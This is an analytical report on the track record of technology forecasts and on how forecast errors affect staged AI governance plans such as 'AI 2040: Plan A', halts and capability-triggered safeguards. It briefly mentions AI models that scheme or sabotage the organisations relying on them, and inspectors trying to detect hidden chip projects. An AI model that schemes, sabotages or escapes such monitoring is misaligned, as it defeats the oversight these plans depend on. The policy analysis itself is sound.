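Mullins's timing analysis used 58 forecasts from expert panels, nearly all of them RAND's. Only 19 of the predicted events happened, on average about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. The panels therefore predicted many events that never happened, and were often too cautious about the timing of those that did.

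Mullins's whole sample, drawn from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations, has the same complication. Its encouraging finding that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early is based only on events that happened, which were 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Leaving out the events that never happened makes the typical slippage look smaller than it was.

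Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a report for RAND itself, called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

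In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. A futurist who regraded the list for the blog Hinesight got similar results.

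The successful forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst failures. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, while less than about half were right in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes, after some hesitation, that they expected about that share to come true. If they gave each innovation a 92.5% chance, their Brier score was 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

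Albright suggests that computing forecasts did well because steady improvements in capability and cost were already visible in 1967. But Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone who extended the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines from 1966 would have expected far more change than occurred. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Nobody in 1967 could be sure which trends would continue, as the one in computing did.

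### Short and long horizons

Two other studies are large enough to compare hit rates at different horizons. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and military equipment of 2020. It also reports the 2013 study's results by horizon.

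| Study | Forecast horizon | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 34% |
| Mullins | 11–20 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 33% |
| Mullins | Over 20 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 36% |
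| Albright | 33 years | It happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | It existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The 76% figure depends on a generous rule, which makes it less reassuring for planners. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by the predicted year, and a tested system anywhere in the world was enough. If someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, the forecast would count as correct. Under the 30% rule it would be a miss, because the window would not open until mid-2012. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifiers such as "if research goes well" from the original forecasts, and they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, though they consider missing a technology just as serious a failure.

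The graders may also have been lenient. All ten were civilian employees of the US Army, and Kott and Perconti, who worked at the Army's research laboratory, argue that such forecasts help in managing research budgets. People tend to grade their own forecasts generously. 24x7 reported that ECRI, an organisation that evaluates medical technology, found 75% of its own early predictions still sound when the technologies reached routine care. Kurzweil gave himself 86% for his predictions about 2009, while Luu, a strict grader, gave him 7%. The two scores may cover different predictions.

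Kott and Perconti, like Albright, found that forecasts about information were more accurate than forecasts about physical things. Accuracy averaged 0.87 for sensing, cyber warfare, and command and control, but 0.65 for vehicles, armour and weapons. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. AI capability belongs mostly in the information group, while robots, power stations and factories belong in the physical one.

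The two studies that used the 30% rule reached different results for long horizons. Fye and colleagues found that the hit rate fell by more than half after ten years, and a larger follow-up in 2012 with 1,055 verified forecasts also found long forecasts less accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In 2018, Mullins, who worked on both the Fye study and the follow-up, found no such fall. The 2018 sample included forecasts of population and natural resources, which often change slowly, and only 47 of its forecasts had a ten-year horizon.

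Even if the hit rate stayed constant, errors in years would be larger at longer horizons, because the window for a hit grows with the horizon. A forecast made in December 2026 for the end of 2031 would be a hit if the event came within 18 months of that date. One for the end of 2041 would be a hit if the event came between mid-2037 and mid-2046. An inspectorate that opened on the forecast date could therefore be up to four and a half years late even when the forecast counted as a hit.

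Accuracy also seems to depend on the forecasting method. Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were better at predicting when. In Mullins's study, quantitative trend forecasts hit 48% of the time and expert panels 16%. However, half the trend hits came from a single NASA report, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND in 1964, so the gap may reflect differences between the documents more than between the methods.

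### Why the record is hard to read

Open Philanthropy commissioned the 2018 study and then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) explains why such studies teach us so little. Old forecasts are often too vague to grade. In 1964 RAND's experts expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 and "high-IQ machines" by 2000, but whether either forecast came true depends on what "reliable" and "high-IQ" mean. Other forecasts are precise but can't be checked because nobody kept the necessary statistics.

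Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so a 45% hit rate could reflect excellent calibration or extreme overconfidence. We don't know how hard the questions were either. Forecasters can score well on easy questions, such as whether the world's population will grow, and Muehlhauser is not convinced by the estimates of what random guessing would achieve. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, so differences in results between methods could have other causes. Even a result without these problems might not apply to the kind of question a particular funder or government cares about.

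The best-designed studies have mostly covered short periods. Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments on world politics, has said that experts' accuracy in one of his studies fell towards chance five years out. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that the measured fall was smaller than that remark suggests. It also includes a chart from a later tournament, where superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. Accuracy may therefore decline slowly for good forecasters, at least within the first year.

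### Self-driving cars, fusion and solar power

Ford, General Motors and Tesla all missed their forecast dates for self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021. General Motors planned robotaxis in large cities for 2019, and in April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million on the road the next year. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024.

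Waymo did open a taxi service with no human driver to the public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It had just paused freeway rides across the United States after several of its cars entered an area closed for construction. A safety regulator who prepared for 2020 would have been on time, but a retraining programme for taxi drivers that opened that year would have been far too early.

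Fusion power has repeatedly missed its forecast dates. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a controlled way to release fusion energy within two decades. In 1976 the American government's plan *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* gave dates for a demonstration reactor ranging from 1990 with maximum funding to 2005 with moderate funding growth. At the existing level of spending, the planners expected no reactor. Actual budgets later fell below even that level, so the early dates were never tested.

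Governments agreed to pay for the experimental fusion reactor ITER, so a lack of funding is a weaker explanation for its delay. In 2006 the partners expected to start it up in 2016. In 2024 they expected research operations to start in 2034.

Official forecasters greatly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 to 244 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Economist's *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world* (2024). Capacity passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but actual growth was about 40%.

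The agency could answer that its projection assumed no new climate policies and was not a prediction, but policy is less of an excuse for the same error in cost forecasts. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 model projections of how fast solar costs would fall from 2010 to 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Costs had been falling quickly for decades, so extending the trend would have been more accurate than the models.

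### Delays on projects that engineers know how to build

Construction projects provide the best data on lateness because they have published schedules. Bent Flyvbjerg has assembled a database of more than 16,000 projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports that 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule, and that 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) found that eight in ten dams finished late and that the average dam took 44% longer than planned.

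The 44% schedule overrun for dams doesn't justify stretching a five-year AI forecast to about seven years. Engineers know that a dam will work and can list the steps to build it, so most surprises add time. Someone forecasting an invention doesn't know the steps. A missing idea may take fifty years to find, or a shortcut may make half the expected work unnecessary, so an invention can come decades early, which almost never happens with a dam. A dam also has one builder, while several companies are trying to build AGI, and its arrival date depends on whichever succeeds first.

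Flyvbjerg argues that promoters deliberately understate costs and schedules to get projects approved. Company leaders who need investors may have a similar motive, but survey respondents and tournament forecasters don't.

Flyvbjerg's figures apply more directly to the government's part of a staged roadmap. Licensing offices and inspectorates are familiar institutions, with hiring plans and budgets that a legislature has to approve. If setting up an office was planned to take three years and overran by the same percentage as the average dam, it would take 4.3 years.

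### How errors grow along a trend

For technologies with a measured trend, we can estimate how quickly forecasts get worse as they look further ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked a past date, extended the trend using only the data available then, and compared the forecast with the actual costs. Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, reviews a decade of similar work.

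Their model treats progress as a steady trend with a random shock each year. If the variance of a yearly shock is σ², someone with m years of data who forecasts τ years ahead should expect:

error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula has two terms because the forecast has two sources of error. The first is the shocks of the next τ years, which add up and give the term τ. The second is the trend's slope, which the forecaster has estimated from only m years of data, so the estimate has a variance of σ²/m. Over τ years, an error in the slope is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ², which gives the term τ²/m.

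With ten years of data:

| Years ahead | Shocks (τ) | Slope error (τ²/m) | Total | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.7σ |
| 15 | 15 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 6.1σ |

The typical error of a fifteen-year forecast is about 2.2 times that of a five-year forecast. Uncertainty about the trend's slope accounts for a third of the error variance at five years and 60% at fifteen. METR's measurements of task length go back only to models from 2019, and with seven years of data the ratio rises to 2.3.

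Suppose a typical shock is half as large as a normal year's progress. The typical error is then about 1.4 years for a milestone five years away and 3.1 years for one fifteen years away. A government hiring inspectors needs to know the error in years, but the 30% rule measures it as a share of the horizon, and that share falls from 27% to 20%. This may help explain why Mullins found no decline in accuracy at long horizons.

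These figures are probably too optimistic for AI. The formula assumes that the true slope stays the same, whereas METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about 3.6. It also assumes a known target level, but no known level on METR's scale corresponds to AGI.

### Seventy years without AGI

A forecaster who ignored all trends could still use one fact. Researchers began a deliberate search for machine intelligence at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and in the 70 years since then they have not produced AGI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. If we start by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely, then after n years of failure:

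chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

With n = 70 that is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. The chance of failing again next year is 71/72, then 72/73 the year after, and so on. When we multiply these fractions together, nearly everything cancels:

chance of AGI within 5 years = 1 − 71/76 ≈ 7%

chance of AGI within 15 years = 1 − 71/86 ≈ 17%

Laplace's rule has an odd implication at the start. It would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too optimistic even for Simon. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, replaces that 50% with a first-year chance based on comparisons with other ambitious research goals. Davidson considered values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reasonable and favoured about 1 in 300. If f is the first-year chance:

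chance of AGI within k years = k ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + k)

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 7% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.3% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The starting date matters as much. If we count from 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition, there have been only 14 years of failure, and Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance within five years and 50% within fifteen. Either date is defensible, so the base rate depends partly on judgement.

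Counting years also gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore made versions that count research effort or computation instead. If the next five years contain as much research effort as the past 70, they count as 70 years, and the chance under Laplace's rule rises from 7% to about 50%. With Davidson's 1 in 300, it rises from 1.3% to 16%. In 2021, Davidson combined several versions into a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

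Evidence about trends can move these figures a long way. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI is near than if it is not

Laplace's 17% equals odds of about 0.21 to 1. For the fifteen-year horizon, LEAP's experts gave roughly 24% and the Metaculus curve gave 86%. The table shows how many times likelier the evidence would have to be if AGI arrives by the end of 2041 than if it doesn't, to move from Laplace's 17% to each of these forecasts.

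| Starting point | To reach LEAP's 24% | To reach Metaculus' 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.5 times | 29 times |
| Davidson's 1 in 300 | 8 times | 150 times |

Five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, would be enough to reach a factor of 29, since together they multiply to 32. AI's recent results in mathematics and on long tasks probably favour an early date at least somewhat, but they are far from independent because they all come from the same few families of models. Reaching a factor of 150 would take stronger evidence, or a reason to reject such a low starting point.

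Fusion also shows how a steady trend can mislead forecasters. From about 1970 to the mid-1990s, the main measure of progress in fusion experiments doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as Moore's law. It then stalled because the next step needed a machine as large as ITER. AI progress could stall in a similar way if each new model requires far more money, chips and electricity than the last. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a stall would be visible much sooner than in fusion, where researchers have waited decades for a single machine.

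## AI 2040: Plan A, a staged plan with dates

Planners' dates can be far off, as they were for dams, fusion reactors and solar panels. *AI 2040: Plan A* assigns years to its stages, so it can show how such errors might affect AI policy. The AI Futures Project published the plan in July 2026. Four months later, three of its six authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, brought their forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) forward to 2027.

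Like AI 2027, the plan is a scenario told year by year. In it, the American government makes only good decisions while everyone else, including China, behaves as they plausibly would. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Thomas Larsen, another author, described the aim as spreading AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### The stages, year by year

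| Years | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal. Companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that oversees AI development |
| 2030–2035 | Companies train stronger AI, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | AI stays at that level while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want |
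| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI that they trust, and superintelligence follows |

The years 2029 and 2040 appear in the plan's text. The years in between come from an article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

Other accounts give different lengths for two of the stages. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives the same order of events in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but has expert-level AI working on alignment for about ten years. If AI reaches that level in 2035 and the handover comes in 2040, that leaves only five years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the opening pause as lasting a couple of years, which would put the first stronger models nearer 2031 than 2030.

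To enforce the deal, the two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then raise the limit on AI's abilities at the same rate.

Companies must also publish their algorithms, though not their trained models. If the deal collapses, both sides should lose much of their computing power. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. Each country would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival seize them.

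### Which forecasts the dates depend on

The 2029 deal has to come before AI can do AI research without people. In the scenario that would otherwise happen in 2030, so the governments have about a year to spare. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten. That gives a latest start date:

latest start = date AI research becomes fully automated − one or two years

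If automation arrives in mid-2030, the work has to start between mid-2028 and mid-2029. If automation arrives at the end of 2028, which was Kokotajlo's median forecast in August, the work has to start between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

If transformative AI arrives late, the two governments may see no reason to sign in 2029. In the scenario, the president acts after several shocks like the one caused by Anthropic's Mythos model, and those shocks could stop if progress slows.

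Once the deal is in force, the governments decide how fast AI improves, so the 2030–2035 stage depends much less on an arrival date. But it still depends on how much time regulators would have to respond if a company broke the limit. The limit ends up at about the level of TED-AI, and on the plan's default path, AI goes from TED-AI to superintelligence in only two months.

Two months gives a government little time to act. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic described a hypothetical case in which an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method and companies elsewhere copy the method. A month later, a report suggests that the method makes models more likely to scheme. The American agency, with 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, takes another month to call the president, and by then the two months would be over.

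The plan also depends on AI changing the economy very quickly. According to ITmedia's summary, AI does about 85% of the work by 2035 and the economy grows by about 100% a year. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the share of Americans in paid work at 8% by the mid-2030s. LEAP's experts expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly.

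Alexander's own forecast is also slower than the plan's. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gave a 50% chance that AI would take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to doing half of them. If AI could do those jobs in 2033, it might not be doing half of them until 2043.

The length of the 2035–2039 pause depends on how long alignment takes, but hidden projects limit how far governments can extend it. "AI 2040: Plan A" calculates that a country using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Ten years from 2029 is 2039, so a plan that ends in 2040 has little margin for error. If the true figure is seven years, the explosion would come in 2036, early in the alignment work.

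Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, the computation needed for a given result would fall about 177,000-fold between 2029 and 2040. The plan is meant to slow this improvement, partly by making companies publish their methods, which gives them less reason to invest in new ones. The critic who imagined the Indian company doubted that governments could do more than halve the speed. At half speed, the fall would still be about 420-fold, so 1,000 hidden chips in 2040 could do what took 420,000 in 2029.

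According to a podcast host in the same discussion, co-author Romeo Dean has since accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. The estimate of ten years or more for hidden projects therefore depends partly on how well regulators do a job no regulator has done before.

### What could prove the 2040 date wrong

"AI 2040: Plan A" recommends the deal but does not predict that it will happen, so someone can expect superintelligence in 2028 if governments do nothing and still agree with the plan. It does predict what would follow from the deal. Those predictions would look worse if the deal failed to hold AI back, or if it worked but brought little economic growth.

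The authors treat 2040 as a flexible date. According to Alexander, they would recommend moving faster or slower if the risks changed. He thinks that if the trusted AIs said in 2040 that they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that time.

To forecast what will actually happen, we have to combine the forecast without a deal with the chance of a deal:

chance of superintelligence by a date = (chance of no deal × chance by that date without one) + (chance of a deal × chance by that date with one)

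Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a company column, reports that Plan A's authors gave it a 3–15% chance of happening. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 is 60% without a deal and zero with one. A 3% chance of a deal then lowers the overall chance only slightly, to 58%, and even a 15% chance lowers it only to 51%.

The odds of a deal will probably change, though. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Faster progress would make an early arrival of transformative AI more likely if governments do nothing. But it could also frighten them into acting, in which case an alarming forecast that was accurate when made might not come true.

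This also makes it hard to compare forecasts from different sources. Metaculus forecasters' dates should already allow for possible regulation. The AI Futures Project leaves regulation out, so its dates should be somewhat earlier even if both groups believe the same things about the technology.

### What the November revision does to each stage

On the authors' November forecast, the scenario's deal would come about two years after SAR. Suppose SAR would arrive in mid-2027 and governments start work in December 2026:

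| Stage | In the scenario | With SAR in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal to stop training | 2029 | Needed within about six months |
| Monitoring equipment | Ready soon after the deal | Ready between December 2027 and December 2028, after SAR |
| Slow scaling to expert level | About five years | Survives if training stops in time |
| Pause for alignment research | About five years | Survives if the limit holds |
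| Superintelligence | 2040 | The date can stay, but hidden projects have longer to work |

The deal and the monitoring lose most of their preparation time. Work on the monitoring equipment would have had to start between mid-2025 and mid-2026, before the plan was published, for the equipment to be ready by mid-2027.

If TED-AI exists before training stops, the plan could lose slow scaling, which is meant to let companies and regulators practise on weaker AI before they have to control stronger AI. Governments would have to either freeze AI at expert level without that practice or make companies give up models they already have.

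The later stages do better because their length doesn't depend on when AI would have arrived without a deal. But a deal signed in 2027 would have to hold for 13 years to reach 2040. *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates somewhat more than ten years for hidden projects, which may not cover all 13. To keep the same margin, governments would have to finish the alignment work by about 2038.

The authors wrote in July that they wanted something like the plan soon because they didn't know how much time was left. They thought companies would probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. They chose 2029 because the story needed a date, and never advised waiting until then. The plan starts with what *Total research transparency would be nice* calls a "crude stopgap deal", which governments later replace with something sturdier.

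In November, in a response that thezvi quotes, they called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. In this version, companies would stop before inspectors could check them. That avoids waiting a year or two for monitoring equipment, but each company has to trust its competitors. In July they had written that they did not expect the leading company to slow down alone. A joint pause would hurt each company less than slowing down alone, but it would have to include the Chinese companies.

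Whether 2029 is too late depends on whose forecast a government believes. Assuming no slowdown, thezvi would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. The mid-2026 Metaculus forecast implies about a one-in-three chance of AGI by the start of 2029, though its definition of AGI includes robotics. LEAP's experts gave only a 20% chance by 2039. A government that trusts LEAP could probably follow the scenario's dates, but doing so would be a large risk for one that trusts Metaculus.

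Critics of the plan's politics expect the deal to take longer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that political leaders would need to see AI and relations with China as a single problem by 2028, and that few do now. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that an alarmed president could quickly compel the companies, negotiate inspections and bind the country to a decade-long regime.

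*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan has no decision procedures. Two governments that disagreed about when to raise the limit would have to invent a procedure while they argued.

Another critic found it hard to believe that people would still have a choice about handing over power after living with millions of human-level AIs for ten years. One author replied that the plan could change. If alignment takes longer than expected, the pause gets longer. If people can't control expert-level AI, governments should stop at a lower level of capability.

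The first adjustment is harder to make than the reply suggests, because a pause that ended in 2045 would give hidden projects 16 years, and the authors expect them to need only somewhat more than ten. The second adjustment makes the plan safer but means weaker AI help with alignment.

### If progress stalls

Other readers worry that AI will arrive later than the plan assumes. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten would have felt better about the plan if it had said more about a world where AI self-improvement stalls or slows. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which otherwise praises the plan, makes the same complaint.

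Late arrival of AGI is a serious possibility even on the forecasts of Alexander, who helped write the plan. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs, and in June he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If the chance that AGI has not yet arrived falls steadily between 2034 and 2045, it will be about one in three at the end of 2040.

Alexander answers that if AI brings only a few pleasant innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't much matter. But it would matter to governments that had already signed the deal. The plan relies on expert-level AI to do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work. If that AI doesn't exist in 2035, human researchers will have to do the work at their own speed. If AGI then arrived in 2045, the deal would have to still be working at least 16 years after it was signed, when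 governments first needed it to contain AGI.

A late AI boom would also reduce the plan's welfare payments. In the scenario, the American government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Paying the 2033 amount to about 340 million people would cost $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government's total spending in 2025. The plan links the dividend to the production of computing power, so the government would pay less instead of going bankrupt, but anyone who had already lost a job to AI would get less help.

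If AI progress stalled, a mistaken pause would also do less harm. Semafor argues that today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if companies trained nothing better. If AI research is harder than AI 2040 assumes, it is also harder for hidden projects.

### Two designs with longer halts

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has a first phase of about 20 years without superintelligence. If that phase began in 2027, it would end in 2047, six years after the fifteen-year horizon.

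Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the halt would last until a safety condition is met rather than until a set date, though countries would phase in the restrictions. Scher and colleagues want the halt to start now because nobody knows when AI might pass a point of no return, and they say the halt could last for decades. People could keep using today's beneficial AI during the halt.

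Each design avoids some forecasts but still needs others:

| Forecast | Plan A | *A Narrow Path* | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When superintelligence would arrive without a deal | To know how soon to sign | To know how soon to start | To know whether countries can act in time |
| How long making AI safe will take | About five years with expert-level AI | About 20 years | Not needed to set an end date |
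| How long the deal must hold | 11 years | About 20 years | Possibly decades |
| How fast algorithms improve | Over 11 years | Over about 20 years | For as long as the halt lasts |

The draft agreement depends least on when superintelligence would arrive, because countries only have to agree that it might come soon enough to justify stopping. They give up many years of better AI if it would otherwise have arrived in 2060. If it would have arrived in 2027, even this plan starts too late unless countries can halt training within months.

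In exchange, the longer plans rely more heavily on treaties lasting. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a deal has the same chance of collapsing every year:

chance that it lasts n years = (1 − yearly chance of collapse)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 11 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years |
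|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 67% | 55% |
| 4% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| 7% | 45% | 23% | 11% |

AI 2040: Plan A includes a complete halt, called Plan S, among its alternatives. The paper presents a halt sympathetically but says that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and restart the race. If that means a 50% chance of collapse within ten years, the yearly chance is about 7%. At that rate, Plan A would be more likely than not to fail before 2040, so the paper must assume that Plan A is more stable than a halt. Faster growth under Plan A gives countries a reason to stay in the deal, but nobody has tested how strong that reason is.

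*AI 2040* recommends Plan S to anyone who thinks a deal would be stable and that training stronger AI early on would add little to safety. The choice between Plan A and a long halt therefore depends mainly on forecasts about diplomacy and alignment research. The date of AGI affects how quickly a government has to choose, but has much less bearing on which plan is better.

One critic in the forum discussion suggested a halt that would do less damage if it collapsed. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. If the treaty failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading AI again, which would give them time to negotiate another treaty.

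One of the plan's authors objected that hidden chips would be worth more if nobody else had any. By 2040 a secret project with 100,000 of them might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be close to automating AI research. The critic answered that most chips probably break after about five years of use and that a secret project would struggle to replace them. The author was not sure who was right, but thought the idea "plausibly as good or better than Plan A".

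## Stages that begin when AI passes a capability test

A government that uses capability triggers doesn't have to pick a year, such as 2029 or 2040, for heavier rules to start. The rules take effect when AI passes the trigger, even if that happens in 2027 and nobody predicted it. If progress stalls before then, they don't take effect.

AI companies already have voluntary policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities even during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four thresholds: two for help with chemical and biological weapons,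 one for AI in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on it, and one for AI that automates research.

Sarma and colleagues propose that governments use capability triggers to start a review of their plan rather than to bring in a new rule. Once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research, they say officials should rethink any plan that assumes transformative AI will arrive late.

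These triggers are less concrete than they sound, because someone still has to choose a test. Suppose "multiweek" means 80 hours of skilled human work, and the length of task AI can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Test | AI reaches 80 hours |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | May 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | October 2027 |
| Real work inside OpenAI, 80% success, from Naam's figure | Spring 2029 |

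The choice of test moves the trigger by almost two years. "More than half of AI research" is even harder to define. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a government that counted code might conclude that AI had already passed the trigger. But Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not think its newest released model is close to replacing its research staff.

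### From a definition to a response

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a useful test of the whole approach, because in November 2026 the company decided that it had met it. The threshold covers two cases. In one, AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, "dramatic acceleration", has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much.
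- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in one year is 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, since experiments also need computing power.

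Anthropic has had trouble settling on this definition. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, and revised it again in April and July. The July revision excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, the threshold would not be met if progress without AI fell to half its old pace and AI brought it back to that pace. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without speeding up. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

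OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. An AI that only doubled the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Measuring the speed-up is harder than defining it. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August 2026 the models scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to tell them apart. Staff surveys are a weak substitute. METR (2026), which reviewed the company's previous risk report in May, found that the company's survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. The remaining option is to track benchmark scores across several models, but these trends show a faster pace only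 after the research behind it is finished.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' AI is just as dangerous. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't overrule the company, and their reviews take time. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came out almost four months later, on 5 November, and on METR's trend the length of task that AI can manage doubles in less time than that.

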